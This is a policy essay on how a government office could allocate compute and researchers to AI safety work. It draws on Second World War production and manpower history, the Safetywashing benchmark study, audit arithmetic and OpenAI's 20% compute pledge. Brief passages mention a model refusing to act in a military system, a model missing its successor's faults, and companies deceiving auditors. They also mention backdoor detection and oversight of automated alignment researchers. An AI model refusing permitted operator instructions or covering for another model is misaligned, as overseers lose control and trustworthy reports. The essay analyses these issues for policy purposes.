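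Somervell was rude, but his case had some merit. Estimates of a growing economy could easily be wrong by several billion dollars, and a target slightly out of reach might get industry to produce more than a comfortable one would. But a target far out of reach does damage, because factories start more than they can finish and steel goes into half-built plants that will have no materials to work with. Somervell also objected to Kuznets's proposed council, which would have combined military strategy with production and social policy and given civilians a say in military plans.

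The dispute peaked at a Board meeting on 6 October. Leon Henderson, who spoke for civilian supply, pointed out that $90 billion was more than the national product of 1933 or 1934. He said that if the Joint Chiefs of Staff could not fight a war on that, the country should find others who could. On 24 November the Joint Chiefs cut the programme by roughly 14%, to about $80 billion.

The new total was still about 7% above the Board's estimate, and parts of it remained out of reach. It called for about 107,000 aircraft in 1943, and factories delivered about 86,000. But it is well documented that a few civilians with good statistics made the armed forces give up nearly $13 billion of orders in the middle of a war. Lacey also argues that the economists' figures helped convince General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, that the United States could not invade France in 1943. That is harder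 to establish, because the campaign in North Africa and British reluctance also pushed the invasion back to 1944.

However, they did it by persuasion. The Board canceled no orders, and the Joint Chiefs chose what to cut. This supports a darker view of the Board, put forward by the historian Paul Koistinen in *Arsenal of World War II* (2004), that an alliance of the armed services and large corporations dominated it. Many of the Board's officials were executives on leave from big companies, and the services signed their own contracts throughout the war. In May 1942 Somervell had proposed putting the allocation of materials under military control, but Donald Nelson, the Board's chairman, refused.

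Later events mostly fit Koistinen's argument. Nathan left the Board in 1943. In 1944 Nelson wanted to let some factories return to civilian production as war orders fell, and the military fought the plan. Roosevelt sent him on a mission to China that August, and Nelson never regained control of the Board. Still, calling the Board a military office with civilian staff would go too far. Somervell would hardly have fought so hard against an agency he already controlled, and a purely military office would have had little reason to employ Kuznets.

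The same mistake could easily happen with accelerators. Suppose suppliers can deliver 100,000 in a quarter, and the Pentagon orders 60,000, the intelligence agencies 25,000 and the Energy Department 40,000. Each order fits within the supply, but they total 125,000, about the same overshoot as in 1942. No department would notice until deliveries fell behind, and a safety institute without a priority rating would face delays first.

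Preventing this would take little power. A few analysts with access to every department's orders, and to company reports collected under the Defense Production Act, could compare total orders with supply each quarter. They would still need a sponsor who could take the result to the President. In 1942, Nelson was the economists' sponsor and brought their figures to the Joint Chiefs.

### Three hard cases

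An office that bought computing only for a safety institute would be a single-customer office, even though its customer was civilian. The CAISI+ proposal comes close, since most of the computing would serve one testing body. Such an office would be simple to run, because the institute's director would decide which test came first. But it would see only the institute's needs. It might buy secure servers that stood idle between model releases while university groups waited months for a few thousand chip-hours. If the institute lent those groups its spare computing time, the office could still operate with a single customer as long as there was enough for everyone. Once the office had to refuse one group in favour of another, it would need a published rule for choosing between them.

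A military office that funded safety research would also have a single customer if it chose projects for their value to the armed forces, even if all the researchers were civilians. Its money would still be worth taking, because the military has a strong interest in models that follow instructions and resist tampering, and much research on those problems would help everyone. But the office might define safety by its customer's needs. In the Anthropic case, the court accepted that a model which might refuse to act could endanger a military system, whereas a civilian researcher might count some of the same refusals as a safeguard. The office should therefore not be the only source of funds, and its grants should let researchers publish results that the military finds inconvenient.

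The hardest case is an allocating office that also regulates developers. There are good reasons to combine the jobs. A regulator that tests models knows which safety problems most need computing, and its inspections would show whether a company had used its chips for safety work. But companies would have a reason to hide problems from an office that could cut their supply, and to flatter it in the hope of getting more. An official annoyed with a developer could also delay its chips without issuing a rule that a court could review. Henderson's worry about the Pentagon's power over contractors would apply equally to a civilian regulator.

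The Atomic Energy Commission combined similar roles for almost three decades. In 1974 Congress abolished it and created a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission, largely because critics doubted that an agency could police an industry it was also promoting. A government could separate the two jobs for AI from the start. The regulator would report on how a company had used its safety computing, and a different office, under a different head, would use a published formula to set the next quarter's shares. Companies that broke safety rules would be fined rather than denied chips.

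### The case for each

The strongest argument for a single-customer office is that it can act on incomplete information. Its staff know what the customer wants, have one superior to satisfy, and can pay from a budget they already control. The Manhattan Project worked this way. Its head, General Leslie Groves, had one aim, and he used the highest priority available to get materials for factories whose designs were still changing. A committee of claimants would probably have asked him for better evidence that the bomb would work than he had.

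An office with one customer could supply safety work faster in an emergency. If a developer found that its newest model was breaking into outside systems, a testing institute might need thousands of accelerators that week. A buyer with standing contracts and its own money could get them while an allocating office was still collecting requests. If the institute didn't have the chips it needed, Congress would also know whom to ask, which is often unclear when a committee is in charge.

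The case is weaker when the budget has not been secured. The AI Arsenal request has a clear aim and a powerful customer, but Congress had still given it no money by December 2026. A fast buyer also gets its speed partly by delaying other buyers. If every department has a fast buyer with a high priority, none of them stays fast for long, as happened under the wartime rating system.

The best case for an allocating office is that it can check whether everybody's plans fit together and correct them if they don't. It can also spot when one claimant has chips but no electricity while another has a powered building but no chips. Small claimants, which would nearly always include safety work, get a hearing they could never get by bidding against the Pentagon.

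Suppliers benefit too, because they follow a rule instead of one buyer's demands. But the rule has to bind the largest claimant, or the office will only divide what that claimant leaves. The War Production Board had the right figures in 1942 but no way to enforce them. An office for accelerators would need at least the power to withhold part of a delivery from any department, including the Pentagon, until the President had heard both sides.

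A government can use both kinds of office. A small purchasing office could buy computing for CAISI, as the Pentagon does for itself, and an allocating office with authority over both could act only when their combined orders exceed the supply. In ordinary quarters the allocating office would only count orders and supply, which needs a few dozen people at most. In a shortage it would already have the kind of figures that Kuznets and his colleagues had to assemble during a war.

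## Whether an office could direct safety staff

An allocating office can reassign 500 accelerators by editing a table, but it can't reassign 50 researchers that way because they may refuse the new job, resign or accept a better offer elsewhere. Jan Leike, who complained in 2024 that his safety team at OpenAI was short of compute, joined Anthropic within weeks of resigning.

A government can try to compel people to do safety work, exempt them from other duties, borrow them from their employers, or hire them. The United States used all four methods in the Second World War, and compulsion worked poorly outside the armed forces. The agency that ran most of the wartime research mainly contracted work out to scientists.

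### Compelling people to work

Britain passed a national service law during the Second World War that let officials direct civilians into essential jobs, but the United States never did. President Roosevelt created the War Manpower Commission in April 1942 under Paul McNutt. That August, McNutt said publicly that some kind of national service was inevitable, but the business and union members of his advisory committee opposed it. In November, Roosevelt told McNutt that he would not press for such a law, according to *Mobilizing Labor*, a chapter of the official history of the war administration.

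The Commission therefore relied mostly on persuasion. Employers in essential industries promised not to hire a worker from another essential employer unless the worker had a "certificate of availability". *Allocating Labor Supply*, a later chapter, shows how weak this control was. In November 1943 officials turned down only 2.3% of requests around San Francisco and 8.3% in Los Angeles. A worker who could not get a certificate could arrange to be fired.

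From September 1943 officials on the West Coast also capped the number of workers at each plant and sent job-seekers to the most urgent plants first. The caps helped expose exaggerated requests for workers. In July 1943 the Commission had estimated that munitions industries would need 1.7 million more workers by January, but their employment peaked in November at only 300,000 above the July level. But the Commission's advisers could not get into the largest West Coast plants to see whether managers were wasting labour.

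The draft was the only strong form of compulsion. From December 1944, a man could lose his occupational deferment if he left his job without his draft board's consent. The Army had inducted about 45,000 men under this rule by June 1945. It normally sent them to a camp and soon offered to let them return to their old jobs as reservists, and nearly all accepted. An attempt in early 1945 to push workers into more essential plants by lowering the caps elsewhere failed completely in New Bedford, Massachusetts.

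The official history attributes the success of such loose controls largely to the nine million Americans who were unemployed in 1940, and says a longer war could have shown the need for a stronger system. No comparable reserve of AI safety researchers exists today. An office could not count on compulsion to make up for that, because employers and unions would probably resist it as they did during the war.

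American law also gives an office little power to compel researchers. Title I of the Defense Production Act covers services, but its priority power expressly excludes "contracts of employment". An agency could place a rated order with a company that sells model testing, and the company would have to do that work first, but its testers could still resign. The wording of the separate power to allocate services contains no such exclusion, so a lawyer might try to stretch it to cover staff.

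The Thirteenth Amendment, which bans involuntary servitude except as punishment for a crime, would be a serious obstacle. In 1911 the Supreme Court struck down an Alabama law that in effect made it a crime for some indebted labourers to quit. In 1918 it held that the military draft did not violate the amendment. Congress could therefore probably draft AI researchers as soldiers and have the Army assign them to testing. Courts would almost certainly strike down a law that made it a crime to resign from a private company's safety team. The Supreme Court has never ruled on a general civilian labour draft, because Congress never passed one.

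### Exempting scientists from the draft

The government needed to know who its scientists were before it could protect them. In 1940 the federal National Resources Planning Board started the National Roster of Scientific and Specialized Personnel under Leonard Carmichael, the president of Tufts College. His staff sent out questionnaires and put the answers on punch cards. Roosevelt called the result a "punch-card index to America's scientists" in a letter that appears in a Swann Galleries auction listing. The Roster's purpose, according to *The National Roster*, a wartime information sheet, was to supply the government with facts. An agency could use it to find a radio engineer, but it gave the agency no power to make the engineer work there.

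A similar register of people who can test or retrain large models would cost little. The Pentagon does not yet have a full one for its own staff. GAO had earlier recommended that the Pentagon put someone in charge of identifying its AI workforce and set a timeline, but that recommendation was still open in October 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* (2026).

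Keeping scientists from being drafted was slower. Harvard's student newspaper, The Harvard Crimson, reported in 1941 that the draft law forbade blanket deferments for any institution and that local boards decided each case. One common type of deferment lasted at most six months. There were about 6,500 boards, and the universities that advised them followed no common standard. In 1942, according to the Crimson, some universities requested deferments for almost all their students, while Harvard did not request them even for its technicians.

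The Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which the engineer Vannevar Bush led from 1941, had its own staff to handle draft cases. Draft boards granted thousands of deferments as OSRD's contractors hired experts, according to *Technical Reports and Standards*, a Library of Congress guide. This protection weakened in early 1944, when the Army wanted more men under 26. *Time* magazine reported that the prospect of losing young scientists gave Bush one of his most anxious weeks of the war. The government then let selected agencies recommend deferments for key men, within quotas that totalled 40,000 across all industries.

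Time reported that the head of Glasgow University had told the Americans, "you cannot turn a fighting man into a chemist". After the Korean War began, Physics Today printed a proposal to go beyond deferment and create a labour draft for scientists. Draft boards would have ordered qualified people into "Scientific or Technological Service". The proposal seems never to have become law.

Draft exemptions are of little use to a safety office now, because the United States has not drafted anyone since 1973. As a smaller step, an office could ask Congress to exempt small testing companies from the annual cap on skilled-worker visas. Universities and nonprofit research bodies can already hire foreign specialists outside the cap, but these companies generally can't.

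### Sending the work to the researchers

OSRD grew out of a committee that Bush and other leading scientists had persuaded Roosevelt to create in June 1940. At its first meeting, the committee decided to contract out research instead of doing it in government laboratories. It surveyed universities about their staff, equipment and current projects, and officials used the list so often that they called it "the Bible". *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) describes how officials then preferred institutions that could do a job with the fewest new people and facilities.

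OSRD's contracts set a general objective and let the researchers choose the method. They typically ran for about six months, and both sides understood that OSRD would extend them if the work went well. Projects could pass review within a week, and researchers often started weeks or months before anyone signed the contract. OSRD also paid part of its contractors' overhead, which was new at the time. It had about 850 full-time paid employees at its peak, while the radar laboratory it funded at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology employed more than 4,000.

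Companies were harder to persuade because OSRD was asking them to take their best people off their own work, and because the first contracts let the government decide who would own any inventions. Several firms refused to sign. Officials then offered most companies the first right to patent what they invented, while the government kept a free licence for defence purposes.

By October 1941, two months before the United States entered the war, the research had involved 78% of the country's top physicists and 52% of its top chemists. These figures come from *Organizing scientific research for war* (Stewart, 1948), an administrative history on which Gross and Sampat rely heavily. Stewart had been a senior OSRD official, and Gross and Sampat warn that insiders' accounts may reflect their own policy aims. Conscription doesn't easily explain such high participation, because few leading scientists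 were young enough to be drafted. Patriotism, money and interesting problems probably mattered more. For younger scientists, the risk of losing their deferments if they left must have helped too.

This model would suit a safety office better than moving people between employers. The office could keep a list of groups with the right staff, approve short contracts quickly, and supply computing time along with the money. Universities would probably welcome this. Developers might be more reluctant, as companies were in 1940, because a researcher on a government project is not improving the next product. Secrecy is a bigger obstacle to safety research than patents, since a method for preventing deception is most useful if every developer can use it. The office could pay extra for the right to publish.

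OSRD's contracts went mostly to a few institutions, and ten states received 90% of the money. A safety office that valued speed above everything else could easily concentrate its money in the same way. It would then depend on a handful of groups that had trained one another's students and shared blind spots.

### Borrowing staff from developers

According to the Congressional Research Service, the Defense Production Act lets the President set up a volunteer pool of industry executives whom the government can call into service for national defense. The government seems to have made little use of this reserve in recent decades, and it suits managers better than the research engineers a testing institute needs. The power to run it will also expire unless Congress extends it.

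The Act's permanent section on voluntary agreements lets competing companies cooperate under government supervision and gives them a defence against antitrust suits. The Attorney General must first find that an arrangement less harmful to competition would not achieve the same purpose. FEMA set up such an agreement with medical suppliers in August 2020.

Developers could use an agreement of this kind to form a shared testing team. If five companies each lent ten engineers for six months, the team would have 50 people, and the companies could agree in advance on what information to share. They should not agree to stop hiring one another's safety staff. Employers made such "antipirating agreements" in 1940 and 1941, and these tended to collapse as demand for labour rose. One that held would keep down safety researchers' pay, and the Justice Department has warned since 2016 that it may prosecute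 employers for simple no-hire deals.

The government can also borrow people in other ways. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets universities, many nonprofits and state governments lend staff to federal agencies for up to two years, which can be extended to four, but it does not cover ordinary companies. In June 2025 the Army gave four technology executives, including one each from OpenAI and Meta, part-time commissions in the Army Reserve. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced the US Tech Force, a plan to recruit about 1,000 technologists for two-year terms. Companies can nominate their own employees for it.

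Neither CAISI nor UK AISI seems to publish a count of the people developers have lent them. Permanent hires from developers are easier to identify. Geoffrey Irving, who became UK AISI's chief scientist, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, who became its chief technology officer, came from OpenAI.

Borrowed staff create a conflict of interest that is hard to remove. Suppose a developer lends CAISI an engineer who still owns the company's shares and expects to return in a year. The engineer should not test that company's models. Testing a rival's models would also create a conflict, because a damaging report could raise the value of the engineer's shares, and the engineer could learn things from an unreleased model that would be useful to the company. If the office barred everyone with such an interest, a team of 50 people from five developers could not test any of those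 developers' models.

Federal criminal law already bars officials from working on matters that affect their own or their employer's financial interests, unless they receive a waiver. An office could add a ban on holding developers' shares and a waiting period before anyone returned to a developer. Those rules would deter many candidates, because shares make up much of what developers pay. A more practical arrangement would be for borrowed engineers to work on test tools and security while permanent staff judge particular models. The War Production Board, which had many executives on leave from large companies, shows why the permanent staff would need to be strong enough to disagree with borrowed colleagues.

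### Hiring against developers' salaries

The Federation of American Scientists memo proposes that a larger CAISI use special hiring powers and higher pay scales. Direct hire lets an agency skip some of the usual steps for ranking candidates, and an excepted appointment fills a post outside the normal competitive process. The government has used both before. By the summer of 2024, agencies had hired more than 150 people into AI posts since President Biden's October 2023 order and expected to hire 94 more by the end of that summer, according to FedScoop's *Agencies have cleared AI executive order’s talent benchmarks, GAO says* (2024). Those hires were spread across the whole government, while the memo proposes 80 to 150 technical staff for CAISI alone.

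Pay is a harder problem. The ordinary federal pay scale had a maximum of $195,200 in 2025, and the special scale for senior scientists that the memo recommends reached about $225,700. UK AISI advertised technical jobs that year at £65,000 to £145,000, with a technical allowance making up more than half of the top figure. Research posts at Anthropic and OpenAI often started at around $300,000 before shares. In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness, who would lead its work on severe risks, at $555,000 plus shares.

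If CAISI paid 100 researchers $500,000 each instead of the $225,700 maximum, it would spend about $27 million more a year. That is more than the one-time cost of a cluster of 512 accelerators, which is roughly $20 million, but it is modest by the industry's standards. An office that could afford chips but not people to use them would be badly designed. Congress would probably have to approve a new pay scale, though, and even if CAISI matched companies' base salaries, it would not match the shares they offer.

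UK AISI's recruitment suggests that some senior people will accept less pay to work in government. A government institute can offer them access to models from several developers, sensitive threat information, and influence over public decisions. These attractions disappear if the institute is unstable or its leaders ignore its findings.

Posts can stay vacant for reasons unrelated to the labour market, as they have at the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division, which helps the department's components apply rules on testing, oversight and monitoring. By February 2026 the division had filled three of its ten authorised posts, GAO found. Officials told the auditors that they were unlikely to fill the rest during a restructuring, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). In April, 29 of the 64 parts of the department's responsible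 AI plan remained incomplete. A council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

At a hypothetical salary of $200,000 each, the seven people the division lacks would cost $1.4 million a year, about the price of 35 accelerators. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendation to address the division's staffing needs, but a year of restructuring may affect staffing more than that agreement does.

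GAO also surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample was small, and some projects were at an early stage. Officials said more access to people who knew the guidelines would help.

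The Pentagon has cut its weapons testers too. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office that oversees operational testing to shrink from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. A safety office with excellent hiring powers could be cut in the same way unless Congress protected its posts.

### AI systems as research staff

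If AI systems can do much of the research, an office may need fewer people and more chips. AI already does part of the research at OpenAI and Anthropic, but safety research may be harder to automate where nobody can reliably check the answer.

The gain depends on how much of a researcher's work AI can take over. If AI makes a share p of the work k times as fast, the whole job becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

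times as fast. Suppose a team of 30 people uses a million chip-hours a year for experiments, and AI makes part of their work ten times as fast. If each experiment needs as much computing as before, the results are:

| Share of work AI speeds up | Whole job speeds up by | Team of 30 does the work of | Chips in constant use for experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 30 people | 114 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 55 people | 208 |
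| 80% | 3.6 | 107 people | 408 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 207 people | 787 |

At 95%, this one team would need more than the 512 accelerators in the largest cluster proposed for CAISI, even before counting the chips that run the AI researchers. At 50%, hiring another 25 people would have had the same effect on output. A shortage of staff therefore becomes a shortage of compute only where AI can do nearly all of a job. People may still choose which danger to study and decide whether an odd result means anything after AI has taken over running the experiments.

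An office that relied on AI researchers would also need a supplier, and the best models belong to the companies it would be testing. It would therefore face a problem similar to the one with borrowed engineers. A developer's model might miss faults in its successor because it shares them, and the developer could change the model or withdraw access. The office could reduce these risks by giving the same task to models from two or more developers, running open-weight models on its own chips, and having its permanent staff repeat a sample of the work.

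## Deciding what counts as safety work and how much it should get

If an office offers chips for safety work, more people will describe their work as safety work. A few will lie, but many more will have a reasonable case, because a lot of research makes a model both safer and more useful. The office needs a rule for what counts as safety work and a way to decide how much computing to reserve for it.

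### Purpose, activity or effect

Under a purpose test, the office admits any applicant who wants to prevent serious harm from AI. This test is easy to run and leaves room for unusual ideas. But anyone can claim a good purpose, and a sincere researcher can still speed up the development of dangerous models.

An activity list names the kinds of work that qualify, such as tests for dangerous skills or the protection of model weights. Applicants can predict whether their work will qualify, and two officials will usually reach the same decision. But the list will go out of date, and companies will lobby over its wording.

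Under an effect test, the office asks whether a project would improve safety more than it improves capability. Suppose a project adds Δs to safety and Δc to capability, while ordinary development adds Δs₀ and Δc₀. The project passes if

Δs / Δc > Δs₀ / Δc₀.

This test comes closest to what the office cares about, but a project can pass it and still increase the danger. If ordinary development adds one point of safety for every five of capability, a project that adds three of each passes easily, even though it brings more powerful models closer. A stricter office would require the extra safety to outweigh the danger of the extra capability. It would have to estimate both, and researchers have trouble measuring even the extra safety.

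### The Safetywashing study

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined whether popular safety benchmarks measure anything other than capability. They use the title word to mean presenting capability gains as progress on safety.

They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They then used a statistical method called principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of test scores on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability score. They compared the models' ranking on this score with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other.

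| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | The model understands long texts (used in research on supervising stronger models) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | It recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | It gives good answers in conversation | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats people alike across age, gender and race | 33.2% |
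| Human-written jailbreaks | It resists prompts meant to defeat its safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the answer the user prefers | −66.8% |
| WMDP biosecurity | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

The capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. The first four safety benchmarks were therefore no more distinct from capability than the capability tests were from one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied had this problem.

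The choice of calibration measure made a large difference to the results. Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy because it also rewards a model for being right. Another common measure, which leaves out this reward, had a correlation of 20.1%.

The percentages are now out of date, since the models date from early 2024 or before. Testing newer models would not remove the method's other limits. A correlation across 26 models does not show what a particular project achieves. If a team makes one model more truthful without making it more capable, TruthfulQA may register a real gain. Ren and colleagues accept that holding the model constant helps, but they found that researchers tend to abandon such norms once a benchmark becomes popular. They also left out interpretability and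 the detection of hidden backdoors, which had no well-established benchmarks.

These correlations would help an office reject an applicant whose only evidence of safety is a higher score on a test where any larger model would also score higher. The office couldn't use them to decide which applicants to accept.

Later work on the problem looks at computing jobs instead of benchmarks. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies classify everything their chips do. They count a job as capabilities work if it has any positive effect on capability, even when it also improves safety. They admit there are many edge cases. Their rule would prevent most relabelling of capabilities work as safety work, but it would also exclude a good deal of useful safety research.

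### Four hard cases

| Project | Purpose test | Activity list | Effect test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model to follow instructions | Passes | Passes if the list includes alignment | Usually fails |
| Interpretability research | Passes | Passes | Unclear |
| Cyber defence | Passes | Depends on the wording | Depends on whether it creates a stronger model |
| Building an automated alignment researcher | Passes | Passes as alignment research | Probably fails |

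A model that ignores instructions can be dangerous, but customers also pay for models that do as they are told. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment*, the 2023 announcement of its safety team, describes learning from human feedback as a current alignment technique. Companies also use this technique, which trains a model using people's ratings of answers, to improve their products. The MT-Bench result suggests that much of the improvement people notice is general capability. The office could still admit a narrower project, such as training a model to stop when its operator says so, even halfway through a task.

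Hardly anyone can say how much interpretability research improves either safety or capability. IFP's *Catalyzing a Golden Age* (2025) suggests that it could help people find hidden backdoors and control models more precisely, but notes that the field has not agreed on which methods will work. An office that required evidence of effect would reject most of this research for lack of data, so a list of qualifying activities suits this research better.

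For cyber defence, the office should consider what a project will have produced by the time it ends. IFP proposes using AI to rewrite vulnerable code in critical infrastructure before AI systems become much better at attacking it. Repairing hospital software with an existing model makes the hospital safer without changing the model. But if a team trains a new model to find flaws, that model will also be better at attacking software, so the team should have to show how it will control access to it.

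The automated alignment researcher is the hardest of the four to classify. OpenAI's team aimed to build a system roughly as good as a human researcher and then run it on vast amounts of compute. Such a system could very likely do capabilities research too, and under Dean and Larsen's rule, building it would count as capabilities work. An office could refuse chips for building the system but supply them for running it on safety questions, with logs of the questions it worked on. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends something similar for a hypothetical government AI project. A board would limit the authority of automated researchers, and oversight would increase as they sped up the work.

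A sensible office would probably apply different rules to claims of different sizes. It could accept claims of up to 100,000 chip-hours if the activity was on an approved list. That is enough for a two-week test on 256 chips or about 13 small retraining runs. Experts would have to review the likely effects of larger claims, because a mistake there could noticeably speed up AI development. The office would consider purpose mainly when a promising project was not on the list.

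### How applicants could cheat, and what would catch them

The easiest way to cheat is to relabel a project. Ren and colleagues describe researchers who present capability work as safety work to please funders, and companies that do so for public relations. They also describe a more innocent mistake, which is to assume that anything from a well-known safety team must be safety research. Applicants can also ask for more computing time than they need, as wartime agencies did with steel, or sell their hours to someone else.

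| Check | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Usage logs | Resold time, idle chips, jobs that don't match the application | A plausible false label |
| Published code and results | Product research that rivals can now copy | Useless work, and anything covered by an exemption |
| Random audits | False labels, if the auditors understand the work | Small amounts of cheating in any one audit |
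| Expiry of unused hours | Inflated requests and hoarding | Pointless jobs run to use up hours |

Logs need more detail than a count of chip-hours. Dean and Larsen would record each research job's owner, chip type, time, code and data, and any further jobs it started. An auditor could then trace a job that began as a safety experiment and ended up producing training data for the next product.

AI Futures Project relies mainly on publication because it doubts that a regulator could separate safety research from capability research. If a company did product research on its safety chips, it would pay for the computing but have to share the results with every competitor. However, companies might then keep their best code and newest algorithms out of safety experiments, making the experiments less relevant to the models that matter. The group would therefore let companies withhold some material,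 such as code that reveals a model's design, while auditors check the full records.

The arithmetic of random audits is encouraging. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies publish descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects, perhaps every two weeks, with larger projects more likely to appear. If a tenth of the computing has a false label, the chance that at least one such project appears is

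1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%.

If only 2% has a false label, the chance of catching one in a single sample falls to 45%, but it rises to about 97% over six samples, or roughly three months. These figures assume that the selection is random and that auditors recognise any false label they see. The second assumption is doubtful for research that mixes safety and capability.

Letting unused hours expire is easy to administer, but it can lead researchers to start pointless jobs at the end of a quarter. The office could reduce this by allowing groups to return hours early without harming their next application.

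A company that receives chips from the office could move its own chips from safety to products, and the office could detect this only with accounts that cover the whole company. Dean and Larsen think that extra safeguards could keep the error in such accounts to about 6%, even if a company tried hard to deceive the auditors. If that means 6% of all the company's computing, the error could be larger than the total amount it uses for safety.

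### How large the share should be

Economists' standard rule for dividing a scarce resource is to equalise returns at the margin. If the last chip-hour given to safety work does $6 of good and the last one given to other users does $4, moving an hour to safety gains $2. The office should keep moving hours until the two returns are equal.

As an invented example, let safety work with x per cent of a country's AI computing produce benefits of a√x million dollars. The square root builds in diminishing returns, as in Gan's model. Let every point taken from other users cost $4 million. The net benefit is

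V(x) = a√x − 4x,

which is largest when a/(2√x) = 4, or x = (a/8)². The number a measures how productive safety work is. The table gives the net benefit, in millions of dollars, for three shares:

| Share for safety work | If a = 10 | If a = 20 | If a = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6% | 6 | 19 | 44 |
| 6.25% | 0 | 25 | 75 |
| 25% | −50 | 0 | 100 |

Each share is best in exactly one column. Fourfold uncertainty about a produces sixteenfold uncertainty about the best share, and the real uncertainty about safety research is surely greater. An office that thought the three values equally likely would use their average and choose about 8.5%. If it added a 1% chance that a is 400, because safety work might prevent a catastrophe, the best share would rise to about 11.5%.

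Nobody can yet measure a, because the main benefit of safety work is harm that doesn't happen, and a good method may take years to reach the models that need it. Many benchmarks mostly track capability, so they are a poor substitute. The office could learn from its own decisions. The share is probably too large if the weakest projects it funds never produce anything that others use, and probably too small if projects it rejected succeed with someone else's money.

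AI Futures Project suggests starting with a floor of around 5%, low enough that little would be lost if companies used all of it for capability research. The government would then raise the floor towards 25% if it seemed to be producing safety progress. This seems sensible, although a government that expected very dangerous models within a year would have less time to experiment.

The source of the computing matters as well as the amount. Gan compares taking it from customers with taking it from capability research. Taking it from customers does not change when new capabilities arrive. Taking it from research delays them, which gives safety knowledge more time to grow but makes customers wait longer for better models. In Gan's baseline, safety work that uses computing taken from customers and is concentrated early cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial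 danger is lower. These results assume particular returns to safety work, so they are not evidence of how large those returns are. Gan also finds that committing to a share in advance has little downside unless safety work itself advances capability, so a loose definition of safety work makes a fixed share riskier.

### OpenAI's 20% and other set-asides

A government could avoid much of this administrative work by requiring developers to reserve some of their own computing for safety work. In July 2023, OpenAI voluntarily pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to work on controlling superhuman AI.

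Six people familiar with the team's work told Fortune that it never received anything close to the promised 20% (Kahn 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). The team got its computing from the company's ordinary budget. Managers reviewed that budget every quarter and routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips. Tech Brew's summary of a 2026 New Yorker investigation puts the team's share at around 1–2%, on the company's oldest hardware. OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people in May 2024.

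The promise was also hard to check because nobody had defined it. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or small amounts followed by a large one at the end. The promise was also based on the computing OpenAI had in mid-2023. If a company promises 5% of its present fleet and the fleet then quadruples, the promise covers little more than 1% of the new fleet. A set-aside should therefore be a share of the computing a company has at the time, measured over short periods and adjusted for the quality of the chips.

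In the summer of 2024 five US senators asked OpenAI whether it would keep its promise of 20% and, if not, what percentage safety research was getting. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* (2024) reports that the company said it would keep its promise to devote 20% to "safety-related research" over several years. That category is much broader than controlling superhuman AI, and a company could fill it partly with work on its current products. The senators therefore could not easily tell whether OpenAI was keeping its original promise.

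In October 2023, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and about 20 other researchers called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. That is much more than the 6% of research computing that Anthropic estimated for one week of July 2026, although the two figures are not directly comparable because a budget includes salaries as well as chips.

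The most detailed compulsory scheme of 2026 comes from AI Futures Project. In its fullest form, it would require companies to use at least 70% of their computing to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research that they publish, leaving 5% for capability research. Companies could instead donate the safety share to nonprofits. The group's modelling assumes that the safety research would advance capability as much as using another 5% of computing for capability research, so about a fifth of the safety computing would in effect be capability work.

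*We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) proposes tying a set-aside to how capable models have become, as measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 169. The 25% figure is based on nuclear plants, where safety often accounts for 20–30% of capital costs. The comparison is weak, because engineers know fairly well what a containment building does, whereas much of the money for AI safety would be spent finding out what works. The capability trigger is a better idea than the 25% figure, because it lets companies accept a duty before it becomes expensive.

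No law seems to require setting aside computing for safety work. The Frontier Act, a bill that two members of the House introduced in July 2026, would mainly let the government suspend the development or deployment of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*. A suspension would not by itself give safety researchers any chips. No leading developer seems to have promised safety work a new fixed share of its computing in 2026, but Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators check its figures on how it divides its computing, which would make a later promise easier to verify.

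### A set-aside or an office

A set-aside would provide far more computing than an office could buy. The five leading developers were using about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so a 5% floor would have reserved around 306,000. At the earlier price of $40,000 each, those chips would cost an office $12 billion. Companies and their customers would bear the cost of a set-aside, so Congress would not have to appropriate the money.

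Company researchers can also work with the newest models, including unreleased ones, which an office's applicants usually can't. This access may be decisive for full-scale alignment experiments, since hardly anyone else has both the models and the computers to run them.

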